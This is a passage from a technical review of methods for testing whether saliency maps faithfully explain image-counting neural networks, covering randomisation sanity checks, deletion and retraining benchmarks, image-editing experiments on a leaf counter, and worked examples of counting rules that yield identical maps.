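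The system counted handwritten 5s with 100% accuracy when the digits were all the same size and didn't overlap. With 4s and 8s that could overlap, its accuracy was 85% for the 4s and 89% for the 8s. When the digits also varied in size, it fell to 57% and 55%. The printed density maps highlight the right digits, but Mills and Tamblyn give no score for location. The maps also contain negative numbers. Near the edge of an 8, the small network's input includes too little of the digit to distinguish it from a 4, so the network adds a small amount to the count of 4s, then subtracts it at squares closer to the centre. A coverage score based on absolute values would record attribution on the 8 even though its net contribution to the count of 4s is close to zero.

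Mills and Tamblyn also trained the system on computer-generated pictures of rubber ducks, where it was 99.4% accurate. When they tested it on a bathroom scene with 16 ducks and some yellow balls, it counted the balls as partly duck. They suggest that it had relied too much on the boundary between yellow and other colours. In the training pictures, a saliency map that highlighted this boundary would also have highlighted the ducks. A second system, trained on pictures that also contained balls, ignored the balls in the bathroom but missed three ducks, one unusually small and two lying on their sides.

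### Training the map itself

Researchers can also train a network to produce a map that falls on the objects. Aich and Stavness (2018) did this in *Improving Object Counting with Heatmap Regulation* after looking at maps from a network that counted cars in aerial photographs. The maps were weak on black cars and cars in shadow, and strong on parts of a train and a painted wall. Aich and Stavness argue that a count label specifies only the total, so a network that misses some difficult cars can still reach that total by counting background that resembles a car. They predict that painting over the train and the wall would lower the count, which a deletion test could check.

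Their remedy, heatmap regulation, uses the kind of count regressor that averages each filter's grid, so the weighted sum of the grids is effectively a density map. Training reduces both the error in the count and the difference between this map and a target map, which has a blob at each dot marking a car. The dots are needed only during training.

The average counting error fell on all four datasets:

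| Images | Error with counts alone | Error with heatmap regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in aerial views of car parks (CARPK) | 10.33 | 7.88 |
| Cars in one car park (PUCPR+) | 8.24 | 5.24 |
| Crowds (WorldExpo) | 19.0 | 16.8 |
| Simulated bacterial cells, 50 training images | 4.53 | 2.67 |

The improvement was not uniform. In one of the five crowd scenes, the error rose from 18.3 to 32.6 people.

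Heatmap regulation is a useful way to build a counter, but it changes what the map can show. When a network has learned from counts alone, a map that falls on the cars is informative because the training didn't require it. After heatmap regulation, the same map shows that training achieved one of its goals. A high coverage score on new images still shows that the network can locate cars outside its training set, but it is no longer independent evidence that learning to count led the network to the cars.

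The trained map also does not show which pixels matter. Each position in the last convolutional layer responds to a large area of the photograph, so a bright position over a car could depend partly on the painted lines of the parking space. An experimenter could check for this by using a different saliency method that goes back to the pixels, or by erasing the lines. Either check would provide evidence from something that the training did not directly optimise.

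### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network learned. For the first, they computed a map from the trained network, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and computed the map again. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and so on until they reached the input. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest as trained.

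For the second test, they shuffled the labels among the training images and trained a network on them from scratch. Because the labels no longer had any connection to the images, the network could only memorise them. They trained it until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images, although it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

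The researchers used object photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and measured the similarity between maps in several ways, including rank correlation, both with and without the signs of the attributions. These were the results:

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The map changes | The map changes substantially |
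| Grad-CAM | The map changes | The map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The signs change but the object stays visible | The signs change but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | The map stays almost the same | The map changes somewhat but still marks most of the digit |

The third row matters most for coverage scores. In one example, the shape of a bird remained visible in the integrated gradients map after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomised. The rank correlation between the absolute values stayed high, but the correlation between the signed values dropped to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began. The attributions were still on the bird, but which parts counted for or against the label had become arbitrary. A coverage score based on absolute values can stay high despite this change.

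This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient and found that the image's structure still dominated, especially when most of the image was black. If integrated gradients uses a black baseline, both methods score 100% for coverage on cell masks with black coded as zero, whatever the network does.

To run the second test on a count regressor, a researcher shuffles the counts among the training images and trains a new network on them. The new network has to fit the shuffled counts closely. If it just outputs the average count for every image, it has learned almost nothing, and its map may differ from the original network's only for that reason.

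A map can pass the tests, changing completely when the weights change, and still mislead viewers about the trained network or fail to draw their attention to a watermark that the network uses as a shortcut.

### Outlines without training

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that maps from guided backpropagation look very much like the output of an edge filter. They also found that plain gradients can pick out edges in a very small network. This network slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. It is effectively a count regressor with a single filter. Its gradient is

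∂*S*/∂*I*ᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ *a*ᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ *w*ₖₗ

where *k* and *l* each run from −1 to 1, *w* holds the nine filter weights, and *a* is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it isn't. Well inside a white cell, all nine ReLUs around a pixel are in the same state, so every interior pixel has the same gradient. The same holds in the black background. Near an outline, some ReLUs may be active and others inactive, so the gradient there differs from the gradient on either side. This tends to happen with random weights as well as trained ones.

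The outlines that Hernández and colleagues saw on their cell masks could have arisen in this way. Their network was much deeper, and Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may apply to stacked layers. But because it is possible, maps from an untrained copy are needed before anyone concludes that the network learned the outlines.

A more specific problem with guided backpropagation is that it can approximately reproduce the image, whichever output the user wants to explain. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed this in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, using a small network with many random filters. For each patch of the image, the ReLUs switch off every filter that responds negatively, so the remaining filters all resemble the patch at least slightly. Guided backpropagation also discards negative signals on the way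 back, so it adds these filters together with only positive weights. Their random differences average out, leaving their shared resemblance to the patch. Together, the patches form an approximate copy of the image. An ordinary gradient gives some of the filters negative weights, so the resemblance cancels and the map is noise.

The proof covers random networks, but Nie and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a trained one. For a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for the network's top class as for classes picked at random. A count classifier's maps for "five" and "six" could also be almost identical, in which case they would not explain why the network chose one over the other.

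### Relevance that forgets where it started

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that some rules for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) lose information about the later layers in a different way. Under the α-β rule with α = 1 and β = 0, each unit divides its relevance among the units below in shares that are never negative. Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 60% of its relevance to the first unit below and 40% to the second, and the second does the reverse. Relevance that starts entirely on the first unit is divided 60:40 after one layer, 52:48 after two and 50.4:49.6 after three. If it starts on the second unit instead, the split after three layers is 49.6:50.4, so the starting point makes almost no difference by then.

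Sixt and colleagues proved that long chains of such layers converge in this way under fairly general conditions, so the last layers can do little more than scale the whole map. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

Allowing negative relevance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In tests on two standard object-recognition networks with 200 photographs, the maps still converged with α = 2 and β = 1, the values Dobrescu and colleagues chose for their leaf counter. Much larger values prevented convergence but made the maps noisy. The simplest LRP rule avoids the problem because it matches gradient times input in ordinary ReLU networks. DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, also avoids the problem.

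In a counting network, a map that hardly depends on the later layers may show which features the early layers detect, but it shows little about how the network turns those features into a count of 13 leaves. The leaf maps may depend more on the later layers, since the leaf network differs from the two that Sixt and colleagues tested. Randomising the leaf network's last layers would show whether the maps do.

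Later work has not removed the concern. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that such maps show which input information a network uses, but not how much each part matters. A reporting checklist, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails sanity checks.

### Recoding the image without changing the count

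In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to the numbers that represent an image, without changing the network's behaviour, to see what happened to the saliency map. Aksoy notes that some methods then gave different explanations for identical outputs.

The algebra is short. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes Σ *w*ᵢ*I*ᵢ + *b*. If every pixel increases by *c*, replacing *b* with *b* − *c*Σ*w*ᵢ cancels the change:

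Σ *w*ᵢ(*I*ᵢ + *c*) + *b* − *c*Σ*w*ᵢ = Σ *w*ᵢ*I*ᵢ + *b*

Every later layer receives the same values as before, so the count, the plain gradient and the Grad-CAM map stay the same. Gradient times input changes, because it now multiplies the same gradient by *I*ᵢ + *c*.

On a cell mask, shifting the pixel values can completely reverse the coverage score of gradient times input. The score is 100% when white is coded as 1 and black as 0. Subtracting 1 from every pixel codes white as 0 and black as −1. If the first layer is adjusted to match, the network's count for each mask stays the same, but the attribution now falls entirely on the background, which gives a score of 0%.

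Integrated gradients has the same problem if the software uses an image of zeros as its baseline, because zero now means white. If the baseline's pixel values shift with the image's, so that it is still black, the map stays the same. A study should therefore report its pixel coding and what its baseline looked like. Calling the baseline "zero" isn't enough, since many programs subtract an average brightness from every image before the network receives it.

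### When the task makes the maps agree

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps from trained and untrained networks don't necessarily mean the saliency method is at fault. In a picture of a white digit on black, any network has only the digit to respond to. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the correct map for an untrained one may do the same. The choice of task affects both the images and what the trained network learns, so it can make the two maps agree even if the method is sensitive to the network.

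They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on only part of the image. In one, a network learned to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image showed a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to report which shape was present, and each was 99% accurate. A third task placed two photographs side by side, and only one of them determined the label.

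Guided backpropagation did well on all of these. For the same image, its map highlighted the digit when the network had learned digits and the added shape when the network had learned shapes. With the pairs of photographs, the map from the trained network focused on the relevant photograph, while the map from a random network covered both. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. They relied on example maps and tested only these two methods.

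These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on training, but they don't show that it responds to every layer. Networks trained on shapes and on digits can differ in their early filters, and a method that largely ignores the later layers could still detect that difference. The reply is therefore compatible with Sixt and colleagues' finding about later layers. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes more generally that the method, the network and the task interact, so no single test can validate a method for every use.

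Many counting studies use the kind of image that Yona and Greenfeld warn about, with white cells or circles on a plain black background. If a trained network and its untrained copy both have a coverage score of 80% on such images, the score can't support a claim about what the network learned, because it would have been the same without training. The saliency method may still be sound.

Adding objects that the network should ignore makes it possible for the score to differ between trained and untrained networks. Suppose a network learns to count circles in images that also contain squares, with circles and squares covering equal areas and varying in number independently. An untrained copy might divide its attribution about equally between the two. If the trained network puts 90% on the circles, training has made a difference that would not have shown up with the plain background. Dubost and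 colleagues' grids of digits also contain objects to ignore, since the network has to pick out the 4s from the other digits.

The training images need to include squares, because training only on circles doesn't teach a network to ignore squares, just as the duck counter's training didn't teach it to ignore yellow balls. The result then applies to the network trained on both shapes, and may not carry over to one trained on circles alone.

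For a network already trained only on plain backgrounds, the total attribution on each object is more informative than the coverage score. If integrated gradients gives each separate cell a total close to 1 in the trained network, and arbitrary totals in untrained copies, then training has given each cell roughly the right weight in the count. But when all the cells are the same size, integrated gradients would also give them equal totals in a network that measured the white area.

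## Altering the image to test what the map suggests

If a map highlights the edges of leaves, erasing those edges should change the count, but erasing a part of the leaf that is dark on the map should not. Dobrescu and colleagues tested the second prediction on their leaf counter.

Their network is a count regressor based on VGG-16, a standard stack of convolutional layers. They chose it over ResNet-50, which was slightly more accurate, because connections that skip layers make ResNet-50 harder to interpret. The photographs came from the Leaf Counting Challenge at CVPPP 2017, a workshop on computer vision for plant research. The VGG-16 network gave the exact number of leaves for 41% of plants, and its average absolute error was 0.74 leaves.

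The challenge has four sets of training photographs, A1 to A4, each photograph showing one plant from above. According to *Leveraging multiple datasets for deep leaf counting* (Dobrescu, Giuffrida and Tsaftaris, 2017), 752 show ordinary Arabidopsis, a small plant common in genetics laboratories, 31 show mutants with leaves of unusual sizes and shapes, and 27 show young tobacco plants. The maps highlighted leaf edges in examples from all four sets, so the team hypothesised that neither the centres of the leaves nor their stalks affect the count.

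### Editing the plants

To test this, Dobrescu and colleagues edited a photograph of a mutant Arabidopsis with nine leaves:

| Edit | Predicted count |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Soil texture in place of the centres of several leaves | 9 |
| No stalks on several of the larger leaves | 9 |
| An extra leaf that doesn't touch the plant | 10 |

They also placed a black box on a photograph of another plant. The network counted 13 leaves when the box lay on the background and 12 when it hid a leaf. Both images contain the box, so its presence alone can't explain the difference. The 2017 study had run a similar test on a ResNet-50 counter, sliding a 60 × 60 pixel black square across a 320 × 320 pixel photograph. The counter made errors only when the square covered part of the plant.

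The edits show that the network could count this plant's nine leaves without the centres of several leaves and, separately, without several stalks. It may still use both. If each can substitute for the other, the count would stay at 9 in both tests, and only removing centres and stalks together would show that they matter.

The printed counts are whole numbers, probably because the team rounded the outputs, as it did in the 2017 study. If so, removing the centres could have lowered the output from 9.4 to 8.6 without changing the printed count. The extra leaf might have raised it only from 9.4 to 9.6.

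Dobrescu and colleagues conclude that the edges matter most, but none of the edits removed the edges. The edits support this conclusion only by ruling out other features, and they have not ruled out all of them, such as the leaf tips. The direct evidence comes from guided backpropagation and LRP, two methods that can highlight edges whatever the network has learned. Edges are harder to erase than centres, because trimming the rim off a leaf leaves a smaller leaf with a new edge. Fading the rim into the soil would be a better test.

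Each soil-filled centre also gave its leaf a second, inner edge, yet the count stayed at 9. A network that counted only by the total length of the boundary between leaf and soil should have given a higher count, unless the holes were small or rounding hid the increase.

The study's conclusions therefore have quite different support:

| Conclusion | Support |
|---|---|
| The network responds to leaves and mostly ignores the background | Maps, plus the black box on one photograph |
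| It doesn't need leaf centres or stalks | Edits to one photograph |
| Leaf edges matter most | Maps |
| The same holds for both species and all backgrounds | Maps |

Both species were in the training set, so even the last conclusion doesn't extend to unfamiliar plants. *Leaf Segmentation and Counting with Deep Learning* (2020) used photographs of Komatsuna, a leafy vegetable, as an outside check on findings from the CVPPP images. A natural next step would be to repeat the edits on those photographs and on images of plants seen from the side.

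### Switching off part of the network

In a test on many more images, Dobrescu and colleagues set the top row of the last convolutional block's output to zero and ran the later layers on the result. They had noticed that this row was bright in every image, although nothing in it corresponded to the plant. Hiding a leaf had changed the row's values by only 2.27%.

Across the training photographs in all four sets, the mean squared error was 1.20 before the change and 1.19 after it, and the share of exact counts stayed at 41%. When the team kept the top row and set everything else to zero, the network undercounted by an average of 9.71 leaves and never gave an exact count.

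This is good evidence that the network doesn't need the row. The later layers had never received a grid with an empty top row, but unfamiliar input can hardly explain an error that stays the same. Unfamiliar input may explain part of the collapse in the reverse test, where the grid was almost entirely empty.

The test also gives an example of a strong response that the output doesn't use, which is why an activation map can't stand in for a saliency map. The saliency map may have the same problem here. Dobrescu and colleagues describe the row as activations in their text, but their caption labels the same heatmaps as LRP. If the row did receive high relevance, the test is evidence against the LRP map.

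Using LRP, they also found that about 40% of the units in the first layers after the convolutional blocks seemed mostly inactive, so they halved those layers and trained a smaller network. It was exactly right as often as the original, though its mean squared error rose to 1.33. A smaller network can therefore do almost as well, but this doesn't establish that the original network's seemingly inactive units did nothing, because the smaller network may use its units differently.

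### What the patch itself does

Covering part of an image removes information and also adds something new, the patch. If the count changes, either could be the cause.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious this problem can be. In photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A network trained on the original photographs was right 76.68% of the time on intact images and 0.5% of the time on altered ones. New networks trained on altered photographs were right 63.53% of the time on such images. Most of the information needed to name the object had therefore survived, and accuracy fell to 0.5% largely because the altered images looked unlike those the first network was trained on.

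In counting, the risk depends on the kind of image. A cell mask already has a black background, so a black patch over a whole cell leaves an ordinary mask with one fewer cell. On a photograph of a plant, the same patch adds a black rectangle, which a network that relies on edges might treat as a leaf or as a gap that splits one leaf in two. The black box on the background of the 13-leaf photograph is a useful control for the first possibility but not the second, because it didn't touch the plant.

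A generative model can instead paint in a plausible background, which is called inpainting. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) tried four such models on images for a seal detector. Two of them often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills. The researchers chose Stable Diffusion after looking at the results, then recorded how often the detector found no seals in the edited images. That measure would be too crude for counting because it would miss a drop from five seals to four.

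Even a realistic fill can defeat the purpose of the edit. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an experimenter deletes the snow, the inpainting model paints more snow, which restores the cue. Similarly, if the experimenter deletes a leaf from a crowded plant, the model might well paint another leaf in its place. The count would then stay the same even if the network counts leaves perfectly.

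### Deletion curves

Single edits test one region at a time. A deletion curve tests the order in which a map ranks all the pixels. The experimenter removes the highest-scoring pixels first, continues in steps until none remain, and records the output after each step. If *I*ₖ is the image after step *k* of *K*, the average output along the curve is

*D* = (1/*K*) Σₖ *S*(*I*ₖ)

A low value is supposed to indicate a good map, because it means the output fell quickly. Insertion instead restores pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, and a high average is better. The versions that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes also fill in missing pixels differently. Deletion sets them to zero, while insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image.

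Researchers designed these curves for classifiers, and they can mislead when the output is a count. Suppose an image has 10 objects of 100 pixels each, and the network counts each object until more than 80 of its pixels have been deleted. One map ranks the pixels object by object. Deleting them in that order lowers the count by one about every 100 pixels, and the average count over all 1,000 deletions is about 5.3. Another map gives every object the same importance, so deletion takes one pixel from each in turn. The count stays at 10 for 800 deletions, then drops to zero over the next 10, and the average is about 8. The first map gets the better result because its average is lower, although the network treats all the objects alike, as the second map correctly shows.

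Deleting whole objects avoids this. If the experimenter removes *k* of the *n* objects in an image, in any order, a good counter should output a number close to *n* − *k*.

The fill also affects which saliency method appears best. Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking changed substantially with the fill. They trace this to an effect that occurs even in a linear model, *S*(*I*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*I*ᵢ + *b*. Setting pixel *i* to zero lowers the output by *w*ᵢ*I*ᵢ, which is the pixel's gradient times input. Adding a random amount ξ to the pixel changes the output by *w*ᵢξ, which depends on the gradient but not on the pixel's original value. A fill of zeros therefore favours gradient times input, and added noise favours plain gradients.

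None of the existing fills Picard and colleagues tested removed information well while keeping the images close to the training distribution. Insertion looked more stable than deletion, but about 80% of its score came from images far from that distribution. A high insertion score may mostly reflect how quickly the restored pixels make the image resemble the training data again. Picard and colleagues propose generating a fill for each network by searching for an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This improved the balance, but anyone using it on a counting network would still need to check that the fill adds nothing to the count.

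### Retraining on the altered images

If the problem is that the network was not trained on altered images, one solution is to train new networks on them. Hooker and colleagues call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. They repeated this with 10% to 90% of the pixels replaced, training five networks each time. The better a map identifies the important pixels, the further the new networks' accuracy should fall.

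Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels, and no better than an edge filter. Two variants that combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of each image did much better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found something similar on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. When pixels were removed according to integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone, but it fell sooner with Grad-CAM.

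Retraining makes it harder to test a claim about one particular counter, because the network being tested is no longer the one that produced the map. Suppose the original leaf counter relies on edges, and the experimenter removes them from every photograph and trains a new network. The new network might learn to count leaf centres instead. Its accuracy would show that centres contain enough information to count leaves, but not that the original network used them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can remain high when several features carry the same information.

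The arrangement of the removed pixels can also reveal the image's class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a classifier only on which pixels had been removed from CIFAR-10 images, not on their colours or brightness. When the pixels were selected using one variant of integrated gradients, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier that received the full images.

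Counting is especially vulnerable to this leak. If a map correctly highlights every cell and the experimenter paints the highlighted pixels grey, the image contains one grey blob per cell. A retrained network can count the blobs, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores badly despite being correct.

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD, makes the removed pixels harder to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours,

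*x*ᵢⱼ = (1/6) × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, a computer solves the equations for all of them together.

When removed pixels were filled with the usual fixed colour and the network was retrained, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight saliency methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so ROAD skips retraining and takes less than 1% as long. Under ROAD, integrated gradients did fairly well and guided backpropagation still did poorly. The poor result for integrated gradients in ROAR may therefore be partly due to the fill.

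ROAD's fill doesn't suit every counting test. If an experimenter removes the middle of a white cell, all the surrounding pixels are white, so the equations turn the middle white again. The count will stay the same whether or not the network uses the interior. Dobrescu and colleagues put soil in the centre of a leaf, which at least removes the centre.

### Comparing fills on breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans. Their classifier labels a scan as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It is a transformer, a network that divides images into patches and exchanges information between them through a step called attention. Blocking attention to a patch therefore removes it without painting over any of the image.

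They drew deletion curves for seven saliency methods and for patches in random order. These are the average scores for some of them, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
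| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the saliency methods did about as well as chance. The black was far darker than anything in the test scans, and even random patches of it quickly destroyed the classifier's confidence. Blocking attention to random patches instead did less damage, and the differences between the saliency methods became clear.

Poolpol and colleagues attribute the weak separation to fixed-brightness fills in general, but their figures support this mainly for black. With white patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.332 against 0.409 for a random order. Filling patches with the darkest value in each scan widened the gap, to 0.323 against 0.476. This is useful for counting because a convolutional network such as VGG-16 has no attention to block, but researchers can still fill a patch with a brightness that already occurs in the image. Any such study should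 report the score for random removal, since it shows how much harm the fill does on its own.

The choice of output also mattered. When the team replaced Grad-CAM's map for one class with an average over all three classes, using absolute gradients, Grad-CAM's score with blocked attention worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to chance. Averaging a count classifier's maps for "four", "five" and "six" could blur the evidence in the same way.

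The study covers one task with 116 test scans, and the classifier was right only 57% of the time. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a map should reflect what a model does even if the model is inaccurate. That is fair, but the methods could rank differently for a network that counts accurately.

### Interventions on game-playing agents

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain programs that learn to play video games by trial and reward. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

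Some of the claims were too vague to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend that each claim state which objects are salient, what representation they imply the agent has learned, and what behaviour results from that representation. Each part then has to be specific enough for an experiment to contradict it.

They tested three of their own claims by changing the state of the game and having the game draw the new image, so every altered image was a proper game screen with no patches. The first claim was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. A map was bright around a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at such tunnels. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the gap was less salient on the left and more salient on the right, so its brightness depended on its location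 and not just on the presence of a tunnel.

In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died sooner, so the agent's behaviour depended on the display. But the saliency of the score stayed much the same, and gave almost no indication of how much each change would harm the agent's performance.

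The remaining claim was that the agent watches nearby enemies to avoid them. In ordinary play, the correlations between an enemy's distance and its saliency were weak, and some were positive while others were negative. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlations ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, which is practically zero. They concluded that saliency maps are good for exploring ideas about an agent but can't establish them.

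The Breakout and enemy tests are limited because they measured changes in the map, not where the agent aimed or whether it escaped. The agent might aim at tunnels on both sides even though the map changes. A counting experiment can avoid this uncertainty by measuring the count directly. It can also redraw the scene, as those tests did. A simulator like the one behind *Synthetic cells* could in principle produce the same image with one cell fewer, although this would also reduce the total cell area.

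### A protocol for counting networks

The experimenter should write down a prediction before running the network on any edited image, and it should be specific enough that the result could prove it wrong. "The network looks at leaf edges" is too loose. The experimenter could instead predict that fading the rim of one leaf into the soil will lower the count by at least half a leaf, and that the same fade inside the leaf will lower it by less than 0.1.

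Each edit needs a matched control, meaning an edit of the same size, shape and fill in a place that shouldn't matter. The effect for an image is the output after the control edit minus the output after the test edit:

*d* = *S*(control) − *S*(test)

In Dobrescu and colleagues' black box test, *d* was 13 − 12 = 1. The control output should also be close to the output for the original image. If it isn't, the fill is disturbing the network and the experimenter needs a different fill.

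For the leaf counter, the tests could look like this:

| Claim | Test edit | Matched control | Expected *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leaf adds one to the count | Cover a whole leaf with soil from the same photograph | Cover a leaf-shaped area of soil with other soil | About 1 |
| Edges matter | Fade the rim of a leaf into the soil | Apply an equally strong fade to as many pixels inside the leaf | At least 0.5 |
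| Centres don't matter | Fill the centre of a leaf with soil | Fill it with texture from another leaf | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Stalks don't matter, even as a backup | Remove a stalk after filling the leaf's centre with soil | Remove an equal area of soil beside the stalk, with the centre filled in the same way | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |

The outputs should stay unrounded, and the edits should use at least two kinds of fill, such as soil texture and a plain soil colour, to check whether the result depends on the fill.

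The number of images needed depends on how much *d* varies. If its standard deviation is 0.5 leaves, 10 photographs give an average with a 95% margin of error of about 0.36. That is enough to detect an effect of one leaf, but not to show that leaf centres make no difference. A margin of 0.1 requires about 100 photographs, which should show different plants because repeated edits to one plant reveal little about the others. The challenge's test sets contain 33, 9, 65 and 168 photographs, so such a study is feasible overall, but the nine photographs of mutants are too few for a precise result on their own.

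## Different counting rules that give the same map

More than one counting rule can fit a saliency map, even when the map is faithful and edits have the predicted effects. A few rules simple enough to work out by hand show this. The first two count the white squares in a black image that contains four separate squares, each 3 × 3 pixels.

Rule A measures area. It divides the number of white pixels, *P*, by 9:

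*A* = *P* / 9

Rule B also uses *N*, the number of pairs of white pixels that share a side, and *Q*, the number of 2 × 2 blocks that are entirely white:

*B* = *P* − *N* + *Q*

A 3 × 3 square has 9 pixels, 12 pairs and 4 blocks, so it adds 9 − 12 + 4 = 1. Any solid rectangle also adds 1. Each row of *n* pixels contains *n* − 1 pairs, so it adds 1. Each join between two rows has *n* more pairs and *n* − 1 blocks, so it subtracts 1. A rectangle has one more row than it has joins, so the total is 1.

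Both rules therefore give 4 for the image. A convolutional network could compute Rule B with four small filters: one that copies each pixel, one for horizontal pairs, one for vertical pairs and one for blocks. The network would add up each filter's responses and combine the totals with weights of 1, −1, −1 and 1.

### Two maps for the same count

Integrated gradients fades the image in from black, so the rules also need values for grey pixels. With black as 0 and white as 1, rule A uses the total brightness. In rule B, a pair with brightnesses *a* and *b* counts as max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), and a block with brightnesses *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* counts as max(0, *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* − 3). A ReLU computes each of these maxima directly.

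Under rule A, the gradient at every pixel is 1/9 throughout the fade, so every white pixel gets an attribution of 1/9 and the attributions in each square add up to 1.

Under rule B, a pair starts to count when its pixels reach half brightness, which gives each of them ½ over the whole fade. A block starts to count at three-quarters brightness and gives each of its pixels ¼. The shares are equal because integrated gradients has a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call symmetry-preserving: inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal attributions. A pixel's attribution is then 1, minus ½ for each pair it belongs to, plus ¼ for each block:

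| Pixel in a square | Pairs | Blocks | Attribution under B | Attribution under A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 2 | 1 | 1 − 1 + ¼ = ¼ | 1/9 |
| Middle of a side | 3 | 2 | 1 − 1½ + ½ = 0 | 1/9 |
| Centre | 4 | 4 | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 | 1/9 |

Each square's total is still 1, all of it on the four corners. Both maps have a coverage score of 100% and divide the count equally among the squares, so neither measure distinguishes the rules.

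Rule B counts squares better than rule A. Removing a row from one square leaves 33 white pixels, for which A gives 3.67 and B still gives 4. For an image of two 6 × 6 squares, A gives 8 and B gives 2. Yet most people would probably trust rule A's map more, because it fills the squares evenly, whereas rule B's map is 16 isolated dots and looks like it came from a network that relies on corners.

Rule B's map is also a poor guide to how edits change the count. Blacking out all 16 corner pixels, which hold all the attribution, turns each square into a plus sign with 5 pixels, 4 pairs and no blocks. Each plus sign still adds 1, so the count stays at 4. Blacking out the centre of one square, where the attribution is 0, lowers the count to 3, because rule B subtracts one for every hole.

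The map contains no error. It averages each pixel's effect over a series of grey squares, which is different from removing a pixel from a white square. The map would still fail a deletion test for faithfulness that removed the 16 pixels, whereas under rule A the same edit lowers the count to 2.22.

### One map for several rules

Rule C is rule A with a ceiling of 9:

*C* = min(*P* / 9, 9)

Like rule C, a count classifier with outputs for zero to nine cannot give a count above 9. As the four squares fade in, rule A's value rises from 0 to 4, which is below that limit, so rules A and C have the same gradient at every step. Their maps of the four squares are therefore identical, even though rule A gives 12 for twelve squares and rule C gives 9.

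Rule C's map of the twelve squares does contain a clue, since each square totals 0.75. The fade reaches the ceiling at 75% brightness and the gradient is 0 after that, so each pixel gets ¾ × 1/9 = 1/12. But many programs rescale a map so that its strongest value always has the same colour, which would make the two maps look identical here too. And anyone who has an image of twelve squares can simply run the network and see that its output is 9.

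A poor counter can also share its map with a good one. Rule D finds each patch of touching non-black pixels, takes the patch's average brightness and adds up the averages. Each pixel in a 3 × 3 square contributes one ninth of its patch's average, so rule D's map of the four squares is the same as rule A's. Yet rule D counts objects of any size:

| Image | Objects | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
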